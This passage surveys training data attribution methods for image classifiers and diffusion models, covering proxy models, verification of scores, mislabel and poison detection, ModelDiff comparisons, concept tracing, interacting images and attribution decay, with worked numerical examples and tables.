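Attribution methods for image generators can also do work in advance. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) trains a separate network to turn images into short vectors, then stores a set of vectors for each training image. All the gradient computation happens before the first query. Timings on CIFAR-10 can understate the time needed for larger images. For one of the methods compared in the paper, the preparation time per image and noise level rose from 13.0 milliseconds on CIFAR-10 to 23.2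 milliseconds on the larger images of MS COCO.

### Attributing with a smaller model

A small network takes less time to train and has gradients with fewer entries, so a developer might compute attribution scores on a small proxy and apply them to a large classifier. This works only if changes in the training data affect both models in similar ways. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry, 2025) tested this first on language models, training small and large ones on the same ten data sets. The large models had 760 million parameters and took 175 times as much computation as the small ones, which had 57 million.

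The small models' losses predicted the large models' losses almost perfectly on most of the six test sets, with an R² of at least 0.97 on four. On SQuAD, a set of reading comprehension questions, the R² was 0.65. Agreement on single questions varied more than one would expect from these averages, which matters for attribution because each query is a single example. Small models that used 370 times less computation than the large ones did poorly on two of the six test sets.

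Khaddaj and colleagues computed TRAK scores on ResNets of different widths and used the linear datamodeling score (LDS) to measure how well those scores predicted the widest network's outputs. On ImageNet, the widest network had about 100 million parameters. Its own TRAK scores had an LDS of about 0.21, and those from networks up to 1,000 times smaller still reached 0.19. On CIFAR-10, the LDS dropped sharply only for networks more than 1,000 times smaller than the widest one.

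This is good evidence that using a proxy loses little compared with running TRAK on the full-size classifier, but weaker evidence that narrow and wide networks depend on the same images. With an LDS of 0.21, TRAK misses most of what determines the large network's outputs, and the two networks may well differ in the part it misses. Khaddaj and colleagues say that better attribution methods could show a different relationship with model size.

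Other uses may also require larger proxies. When Khaddaj and colleagues used attribution scores to select training text for the 760-million-parameter model, the benefit began to decline once the proxy took a quarter as much computation to train, though the selected text still worked better than a random selection.

In the ImageNet budget, a proxy reduces the time spent training and computing gradients, but not the 105 GB per model, which depends on the projection dimension and the number of images. It also doesn't reduce the compute needed for testing, because the LDS test requires retraining the large classifier.

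### Without the weights or the training data

Someone outside the company that trained a classifier may know its general design but not its parameters. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* tests how well a proxy model works in that situation. The target was a ResNet-9 trained on pictures of cats and dogs. The researchers trained other networks on the same 5,000 images as proxies, used them to compute TRAK scores, and compared the scores' predictions with 50 retrained copies of the target.

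| Proxy | Size relative to target | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| Same design | 1.00 | 0.324 |
| Wider ResNet-9 | 1.57 | 0.324 |
| Deeper ResNet-9 | 2.28 | 0.277 |
| Smaller ResNet-9 | 0.25 | 0.284 |
| Very small residual network | 0.015 | 0.212 |
| Plain convolutional network | 0.055 | 0.137 |
| ResNet-18 | 2.31 | 0.099 |
| Fully connected network | 0.041 | 0.052 |

The study concludes that attribution remains feasible if the outsider knows the architecture family. The ResNet-18 result suggests that this is too optimistic, because the LDS fell by more than two-thirds even though ResNet-18 and ResNet-9 are both residual networks. The outsider needs a fairly close match in design. This also limits what can be concluded from the ImageNet results of Khaddaj and colleagues, because they changed only the width of their networks.

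Access to the target's predictions hardly helped. Training proxies to imitate the target's outputs brought the outputs closer together but left the LDS almost unchanged. Networks can make similar predictions and still have very different gradients.

An outsider who knows the full design can even skip training. TRAK scores from ResNet-9s with random parameters had an LDS above zero, and averaging over more of these networks raised the LDS. For GPT-2 fine-tuned on encyclopedia articles, scores from the model before fine-tuning had an LDS of 0.182, slightly higher than the 0.161 from the fine-tuned model. With only 50 retrained models, this difference could be noise, but the result suggests that much of what TRAK measures in this case is already present before fine-tuning.

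All of these approaches need the training data, because they work by scoring its examples. When the data isn't available, the study points to membership inference, which tries to determine whether a given example was in the training set. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, but a summary doesn't let outsiders compute gradients.

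### Checking scores that someone else computed

If a developer pays people according to how much their images contributed, those people have a reason to check the scores. In *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution*, Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel (2025) propose a way to check them with far less computation than it takes to produce them. The checker needs the training data and the training program, but the number of models the checker must train doesn't depend on the number of images.

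A simple check would be to train models on random subsets and measure the mean squared error of the developer's predictions. Measuring this error to within ε takes a number of runs proportional to 1/ε². However, a low error doesn't rule out cheating. If the developer halves every score to save money, the error rises by a quarter of the variance that the correct scores explain, and the checker can't tell this increase from the error that any additive prediction would make.

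The checker therefore has to compare the developer's error with the lowest error that any set of additive scores could achieve. A method by Saunshi and colleagues estimates this minimum without finding the best scores. It compares the outputs of models trained on pairs of subsets that overlap to different degrees, and infers from the pattern how much of the variance comes from single images and how much from their interactions. This takes about 1/ε³ runs, most of which Karchmer and colleagues shift to the developer:

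1. The checker chooses about 1/ε³ random subsets and a seed for each, secretly marks about 1/ε² of them, and sends the full list to the developer.
2. The developer trains a model on each subset and returns the models with the attribution scores.
3. The checker retrains the marked models and rejects the scores if any of them doesn't match the developer's version.
4. If they all match, the checker uses the models to estimate both errors, and accepts the scores if the two are close enough.

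A developer who falsifies many models will probably fail the comparison in step 3, and Karchmer and colleagues prove that falsifying only a few can't distort the estimates enough to matter. Ignoring constants, for an ε of 0.1 the developer needs about 1,000 runs and the checker about 100. For the ImageNet ResNet-18, 100 runs take about 29 hours. The required number of runs grows only with the logarithm of the number of queries, so more queries add few runs.

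The guarantee covers predictions for whole subsets and is much weaker for a single contributor. With random halves of the data, changing one image's score by δ raises the mean squared error by only δ²/4 above the minimum. Even with ε at 0.01, which takes about 10,000 runs, the developer could change one score by 0.2 in log-odds and still pass. Most images have far smaller effects than that.

A developer who used TRAK in good faith could also fail the check, because it compares the scores with the best possible additive ones, and TRAK's scores on ImageNet may be far from these. The checker could prevent this by accepting a larger ε, but that would also make cheating easier.

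## What can the scores reveal about a classifier, and where do they mislead?

People use attribution scores to clean training sets, explain mistakes, compare training procedures and find out where a network learned something. A simpler method for any of these purposes is to look for similar images. This usually means running every image through the trained network, recording the activations of a late layer (the image's features), and ranking the training images by how closely their features match those of the query image. Similarity search takes one forward pass per image and no gradients or retraining, so attribution is worth the extra computation only where it gives better results.

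The two approaches are closely related, because the dot product of two images' last-layer gradients is the dot product of their features times that of their errors. Suppose a classifier separates trucks from cars, and the query is a truck to which it gives a 70% probability of being a truck. Two training images each have a feature similarity of 0.9 to the query. One is a truck to which the classifier gives a 99% probability of being a truck, and the other is a car to which it gives a 40% probability of being a truck. The error is the predicted probability minus the label (1 for a truck, 0 for a car), so it is −0.3 for the query, −0.01 for the training truck and 0.4 for the car. The gradient products are 0.9 × (−0.3) × (−0.01) = 0.0027 for the truck and 0.9 × (−0.3) × 0.4 = −0.108 for the car. By this measure, training on the car raises the query's loss forty times as much as training on the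 truck lowers it. Feature similarity gives both images the same score, because it ignores the labels and how well the network has fitted them.

Similarity can still be a good guide to influence. *Evaluating Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2023) used image generators adapted to known example pictures, so it was clear which pictures had shaped an output. Comparing images in standard feature spaces identified those pictures far more often than chance, though the paper warns that looking similar is not the same as having influence.

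### Wrong labels and poisoned images

Pruthi and colleagues tested TracIn on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the labels wrong. Checking the first 10,000 images in its self-influence ranking would find at least 4,000 wrong labels, or two in every five images. If only 1% of the labels were wrong and the ranking worked equally well, checking the same number would find about 400, or one in 25, which is still four times the rate from checking images at random.

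Finding wrong labels doesn't require linking training images to queries. TracIn's self-influence is the squared length of an image's own gradient, summed over checkpoints. For the last layer, the squared gradient length is the squared error times the squared length of the features, so the ranking largely reflects how badly the network fits each image during training. Zhu and Cangelosi argue that self-influence has a firmer theoretical basis than simple signals such as the loss, but this doesn't show that self-influence finds more wrong labels. Methods without any attribution also do well.

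*On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tracks how uncertain the network is about each image during training. This uncertainty falls steadily for correctly labelled images but stays fairly high for mislabelled ones. On four medical image datasets, this signal detected wrong labels better than existing methods.

*Adaptive Label Error Detection* (Chaudhry, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) looks for wrong labels without attribution scores. It fits a multidimensional normal distribution to the features of each class, then uses a likelihood ratio to test whether an image's features fit its label. On several medical data sets, the method found more wrong labels than established detectors without losing precision. In one example, fine-tuning a network on the corrected labels reduced its test errors by 33.8%. These results aren't directly comparable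 with TracIn's on CIFAR-10, but they show that finding wrong labels doesn't require attribution.

Self-influence scores find random labelling mistakes more easily than systematic ones. If an annotator had labelled every husky as a wolf, the classifier could learn the wrong label for each image from the others, so each would have low self-influence.

The same problem arises with poisoned images, which an attacker adds to the training set to control certain predictions. Hammoudeh and Lowd give them as one reason to study influence. If an attacker adds 100 pictures with a small yellow sticker, all labelled "dog", the classifier may learn to call anything with the sticker a dog. Removing one picture leaves 99 from which it can learn the same rule, so each has almost no leave-one-out effect, and a search for images with high self-influence would probably miss them.

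Starting from a suspicious prediction and looking for a cluster among its highest-scoring training images would be better. TRAK divides credit among similar images, so each poisoned image would get about 1% of the total effect, but that might still stand out among 50,000 mostly tiny scores. Feature similarity might also find the cluster, because a network that has learned to react to the sticker probably gives stickered images similar features.

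### Explaining a particular error

To explain why a classifier gets a query wrong, researchers look for opponents, the training images with the most negative scores. If the log-odds of the correct class average −0.8 and the scores of ten opponents add up to −1.5, an additive method predicts log-odds of 0.7 without those images, which would usually make the prediction correct. To check this explanation, researchers can remove the ten images, retrain with several seeds, and compare the result with that of removing ten random images of the same classes.

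The main published experiments turn correct predictions into errors rather than correcting errors. They provide the clearest evidence that attribution can beat feature similarity at finding influential training examples. Datamodels did so on CIFAR-10 and TRAK did so on CLIP, both by a wide margin.

Even when the scores identify the right images, a person has to guess why those images matter. If the top opponents of a misclassified boat all show aeroplanes against a blue background, the cause could be the colour, the shape or both. High-scoring examples may also lack the property that seems most relevant. *Under the Influence* tested influence functions on language models trained with and without sentences of a known kind. With the best method for each task, up to 86% of the ten highest-scoring sentences had the relevant property for one point of grammar, but only 30% did for another and at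 most 35% did for facts. Each model was trained with only one seed, and a simple search for overlapping words beat influence functions on one of the four points of grammar and matched them on another.

### Comparing two training procedures

Shah, Park and colleagues (2022), in *ModelDiff*, use datamodels to find out how two training procedures differ in what they learn from the same images:

1. They fit a datamodel for every test image under each procedure, and scale each list of weights to length 1.
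2. From each list for one procedure, they subtract the part that points in the same direction as the other procedure's list. With two training images and weights of (0.8, 0.6) and (1, 0), this leaves (0, 0.6), so the difference lies in the second image.
3. They find the main directions in which the remaining weights vary, and collect the test images that align best with each direction.
4. A person guesses what those test images have in common, adds it to other images and measures how both kinds of model respond.

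One comparison used networks trained on photographs of 17 kinds of animal, with and without random crops and flips. One of the directions grouped images of spiders on webs. Shah and colleagues then overlaid a faint web on every test image, which made networks trained with crops and flips noticeably more likely to predict "spider" and hardly affected the others. For this and five other tests, the table shows the change in the probability of the named class, in percentage points, averaged over 500 models per training procedure.

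| Pattern added | Class | Effect under one procedure | Effect under the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider web | Spider | With crops and flips: +11 | Without: +1 |
| Yellow polka dots | Salamander | With crops and flips: +14 | Without: +2 |
| Yellow square | Land bird | Trained from scratch: +12 | Pretrained on ImageNet: −4 |
| Human face | Land bird | Pretrained on ImageNet: +4 | Trained from scratch: −1 |
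| Black-and-white patch | Dog | Small steps, large batches: +14 | Large steps, small batches: +9 |
| Two rectangles | Truck | Small steps, large batches: +7 | Large steps, small batches: +2 |

The paper gives the spider-web effect with crops and flips as 11, 13 and 15 points in different places, but always gives 1 point without them. The procedures also differed in overall accuracy, most widely for the bird classifiers (89% and 64%), so some of the differences may reflect a generally weaker classifier.

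These results are convincing because the last step doesn't rely on attribution. Researchers use the scores to choose a pattern to test, then get their evidence by adding it to other images. Someone might have reached the same guesses with far less computation by browsing clusters of images with similar features. But it is hard to directly compare the features of separately trained networks, which have no common coordinates. Datamodels always have one weight per training image, so researchers can compare the weights from two procedures one by one.

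Comparing the networks' predictions is simpler, but it reveals nothing about images where the networks agree. Shah and colleagues found similar differences even when they kept only those images.

The method requires training many models. The three comparisons used 440,000 in total, although a tenth as many gave similar datamodels. The findings apply to training procedures and may not hold for every network a procedure produces.

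### Tracing a concept to its training images

A network may represent a property such as "contains a snake" without having a class for it. Researchers test for this with a probe, a linear classifier trained to detect the property from one layer's activations. If the probe succeeds, attribution can use its output as the model output.

Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, traced concepts learned by ResNet-18s back to training images, using networks trained on a tenth of ImageNet. They trained probes for snakes and for abrupt changes from fine detail to a smooth surface, then used TRAK with 20 networks to score the training images. The highest-scoring images for the snake concept showed whole snakes in deeper layers and snake-like textures in an early layer. One of the top images for changes in detail showed pomegranate seeds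 against a plain background.

Konz and colleagues then removed the 100, 1,000 or 10,000 highest-scoring images, retrained the networks and fitted new probes. The probes worked as well as before, even without the top 10,000 images (about 8% of the training set). The researchers conclude that networks learn these concepts from many images rather than a few special ones.

That is plausible, but the experiment is a weak test of it. The snake probe had its own fixed training set of 4,374 images, half of them snakes. If the network had good general features, such a probe might recognize snakes even if the network had never seen one. The other concept had only 20 test images, so accuracy could change only in steps of five points. If TRAK had picked the wrong images, the result would have looked the same. It would be useful to compare this with removing the images whose features lie furthest in the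 probe's direction, which wouldn't require any gradients.

Nolting, Schild and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?*, studied a network that recognizes individual gorillas. A probe could tell males from females among animals that neither it nor the network had been trained on, with an AUC of up to 0.91. To attribute the probe's output, they used the score

score of i = λᵢ × (features of i · features of the query)

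where λᵢ is a coefficient from fitting the probe. This is feature similarity with a weight for each training image, so only the weights separate attribution from a plain similarity search.

The weights do matter. Blackbacks, young males that look rather like adult females, were four times as common among the highest-scoring images as in the training data. This makes sense because hard cases determine where the boundary between two classes lies. But an animal can contribute a lot to a concept without being necessary for it. Removing all the images of any one animal and refitting the probe changed its AUC by at most 0.016, and sometimes improved it.

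However, Nolting and colleagues refitted only the probe, and the network had still been trained on the removed animal. The general-purpose network they started from separated the sexes about as well before any gorilla training, so it probably learned this distinction from its earlier training data, which the attribution didn't cover.

### Dependence on data and computation inside the network

Attribution scores describe how an output depends on the training data, but they reveal little about how the network computes that output. Two networks might depend on the same pictures of spiders even if one recognizes webs and the other legs. A researcher has to change the input or the network and observe how the output changes to tell them apart.

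Nolting and colleagues did both kinds of analysis. They added the probe's direction for the opposite sex to the activations of a middle layer, then checked which other gorilla the network ranked as most similar. The match switched from the same sex to the opposite sex for 24% of the pictures, compared with less than 4% for random directions. This is good evidence that the network uses information about sex, which neither the probe's accuracy nor its attribution scores could show.

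They also traced the scores back to the pixels. In pictures of females nursing an infant, the relevant pixels were often on the infant. The network may therefore be using infants as a shortcut for recognizing females, but confirming this would require a test, such as editing the infant out of the picture.

This limitation matters less for the many practical decisions that depend only on the effect of the data. Someone deciding whether to delete an image or pay its owner may not need to know what the network does internally. When the mechanism does matter, researchers can use the scores to choose an experiment, as in *ModelDiff*.

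### Errors that come from the seed

Attribution to training data also can't explain why two runs on the same data disagree. Suppose a two-class classifier's log-odds for the correct class on a query are normally distributed across seeds, with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 1. About 38% of runs then get the query wrong. If removing 20 opponents raises the mean to 0.8, the share falls to about 21%. The scores correctly identify images that make the error more common, but they can't explain why a particular run made it.

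This is a serious limitation for image classifiers, because their seed noise is large. MAGIC can estimate whether this particular run would have been correct without the 20 images, but a different seed might have corrected the error with all the images still in place. Blaming the images therefore also requires checking how often removing them corrects the error across seeds.

### Images that hide one another

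Two copies of a picture can each have a leave-one-out effect of zero even if removing both changes the prediction a lot. The effect is usually less extreme, and linear regression shows how it arises. For a line through the origin, Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, give an exact formula for removing any set of points:

fall in the slope = (sum of x · r over the removed points) / (sum of x² over the remaining points)

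where r is a point's vertical distance from the original line. Take the points (1, 1) and (2, 2) and two copies of (3, 6). The slope is 1.783, and x · r is 1.957 for each copy. Removing one copy lowers the slope by 1.957/14 = 0.140. Removing both lowers it by 3.913/5 = 0.783, which is 5.6 times as much, because the top of the fraction doubles while the bottom shrinks. The table shows what happens with more copies.

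| Copies of (3, 6) | Fall in slope from removing one | Sum of the single effects | Fall in slope from removing all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.643 | 0.643 | 0.643 |
| 2 | 0.140 | 0.280 | 0.783 |
| 5 | 0.022 | 0.110 | 0.900 |
| 10 | 0.006 | 0.055 | 0.947 |

When a training set contains ten copies of an image, the copies' individual effects add up to less than 6% of their joint effect. A low score is therefore weak evidence that an image's content doesn't matter. *Groups Don't Move as One*, which studies how summed scores can hide differences within a group, warns against treating influence estimates as definitive evidence about individual examples.

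### Finding the most influential set

Hidden effects also make it hard to find the set of images that matters most. Konrad and Kuschnig give an example with five points, where the aim is to remove the three that change the slope most. One point has the largest effect on its own, so a search that adds one point at a time picks it first. But the best set is three other points, none of which stands out individually. Trying every combination is rarely possible. Checking every set of ten points out of 100 would take about 200 days at a million sets per second.

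For a single regression coefficient, Konrad and Kuschnig found a fast method guaranteed to find the set of points whose removal changes the slope most. It gives every point the score x · r + η · x², selects the highest-scoring points, and calculates how much removing them would change the slope. It then uses that change as the new value of η and repeats until the selection stays the same. The method requires the effect to be a ratio of two sums, and deep networks have no such formula. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) shows that taking the examples with the highest individual scores can fail even in linear regression, partly because the effect of removing several examples together can differ from the sum of their individual effects.

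*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* describes a correction for neural networks that adds a term for every pair of examples in the group, based on how similarly they affect the output. In logistic regression, the term depends on the similarity of the two examples and the product of their errors. Similar images with the same label are partly redundant, while similar images with different labels complement each other because they mark the boundary between the classes.

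The paper tested groups of similar examples on six combinations of data set and model, including a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10. The corrected estimates matched retraining better than summed influence every time, with rank correlations up to 0.67 higher. TRAK and TracIn did about as well as summed influence. But the correction accounts only for curvature in the output, not in how the parameters respond to removing the examples. In the regression above, the output is the slope, so the correction would be zero and the whole error would remain.

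The paper also reports a case where feature similarity did better than ordinary influence scores. Each method selected 5% of a pool of training examples for a language model with eight billion parameters, and the results were averaged over seven tasks. Selection by summed influence scored 57.3, below the 63.0 for random selection. Two methods based on feature similarity scored 61.1 and 61.8. Influence with the pairwise correction scored 66.9, although feature similarity was still better on school mathematics problems. In a related test on handwritten digits, summed influence chose small sets dominated by a few classes, so redundancy probably explains much of its poor result.

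Researchers who know which images belong together can avoid some of these problems by removing and scoring them as a group. They can use feature similarity to find near-duplicates beforehand, but it helps less when the images that can replace one another look quite different.

### Attribution decay in image generators

In *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, Dai and Gifford (2026) studied what happens when such redundancy is spread across a whole data set. They removed one image, or all the images of one person or by one artist, and compared a generator's output before and after. They define the counterfactual radius as the largest change that any single removal causes. If the radius is close to zero, the output doesn't depend noticeably on any one image, person or artist.

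Retraining for every removal would take far too long, so they built generators whose parts can be switched off. A diffusion model creates a picture by gradually removing noise, and at each step it predicts what the clean picture looks like. Dai and Gifford trained several such models, called components, on different parts of the data and averaged their predictions. Every image goes to its own combination of components. With four components and two per image, there are six combinations:

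| Image | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 | Component 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | | |
| B | yes | | yes | |
| C | yes | | | yes |
| D | | yes | yes | |
| E | | yes | | yes |
| F | | | yes | yes |

Switching off components 1 and 2 removes image A. The remaining components were not trained on A, but between them they were trained on all the other images. The number of combinations grows very quickly as components are added. Using 20 components, with ten per image, gives 184,756 combinations, more than enough for the largest training set in the study.

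The study covered 24 such ensembles, trained on between 256 and 162,770 images from seven collections. Dai and Gifford kept the starting noise and any prompt the same, so only the components changed. The average radius shrank as the training set grew, whether they compared pixels or image features. They call this attribution decay, and it also appeared when they removed all the images of a person or by an artist. In a training set of 1,336 artworks, removing Robert Campin's work changed one output considerably. In a set of 50,000, removing Thomas Jones's work left a different output almost unchanged, although the closest training picture to it was a Jones landscape.

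In a further experiment, Dai and Gifford divided the data into 96 equal parts and removed one part at a time. The radius still fell as the data set grew, which ruled out the explanation that it falls only because one image is a smaller share of a larger set. They also trained 1,282 ordinary diffusion models from scratch on digits, leaving out each image in turn, and found a smaller radius with 1,024 images than with 256.

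The study also tested attribution by similarity. For each output, Dai and Gifford found the closest training image, removed it from the training data and generated the output again. If the removed image was still the closest to the new output, the attribution must have been wrong. Some outputs change whichever image is removed, so they divided the share of outputs that failed this test by the share whose closest image stayed the same after a random image was removed. For example, shares of 60% and 80% give a false attribution rate of 75%. This rate rose with the size of the training set.

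In *When AI art has no author*, a WebWire press release about the study, Gifford calls this the first exact method for deleting data efficiently on a large scale. It is exact in that the remaining components keep no trace of the removed image. But the result isn't the same as retraining on everything else. In the example above, removing A leaves F in both remaining components and every other image in only one. Switching off half the components can also change the output by itself. Components trained on more data may agree with each other more, which could account for some of the decay. The 1,282 ordinary models avoid this problem, but only for very small training sets.

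Whether an output counts as "unattributable" also depends on how small a change one ignores. For simple black-and-white digits, only 14 of 3,731 outputs stayed exactly the same after every removal.

A removed work may have influenced the model even if the output stays the same without it. Dai and Gifford suspect that decay happens because the important features are repeated throughout the data, like the copies of (3, 6) in the regression. Yavuz (2026), in *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, gives the example of David Hockney's painting *A Bigger Splash*. A generator trained without it could still produce something similar if the data contained parodies or other pictures derived from it. Dai and Gifford measure dependence on one image, person or artist at a time, and they accept that attribution to larger groups may still work.

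### Would a classifier behave the same way?

Dai and Gifford expect attribution decay in other kinds of model because redundancy is a property of the data. Image classifiers show signs of it, since most leave-one-out effects are too small to measure. If the output is only the predicted class, removing one training image should not change it for most queries.

Feldman and Zhang found ImageNet test images whose classification depended strongly on one memorized training image, even in a set of 1.28 million. A larger collection would include more similar pictures of common objects, but it would also add rare objects with few similar images. Single images may matter most for unusual queries and errors, which people often want explained.

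Researchers could use the ensemble design to test this on classifiers by averaging the components' log-odds. For ImageNet, 23 components with 11 per image would provide enough combinations. Training them would take about seven hours on one A100 at the speed Park and colleagues reported for ResNet-18.

Random variation would be the main difficulty. If the log-odds of single components have a standard deviation of 1, switching off 11 of 23 would typically shift the average by about 0.2, even if the removed image had no effect. ImageNet would use almost every possible combination, so the largest shift would be around 0.75 by chance alone. Reducing the typical shift to 0.05 would take about 400 components, and the method would then closely resemble Feldman and Zhang's estimator.
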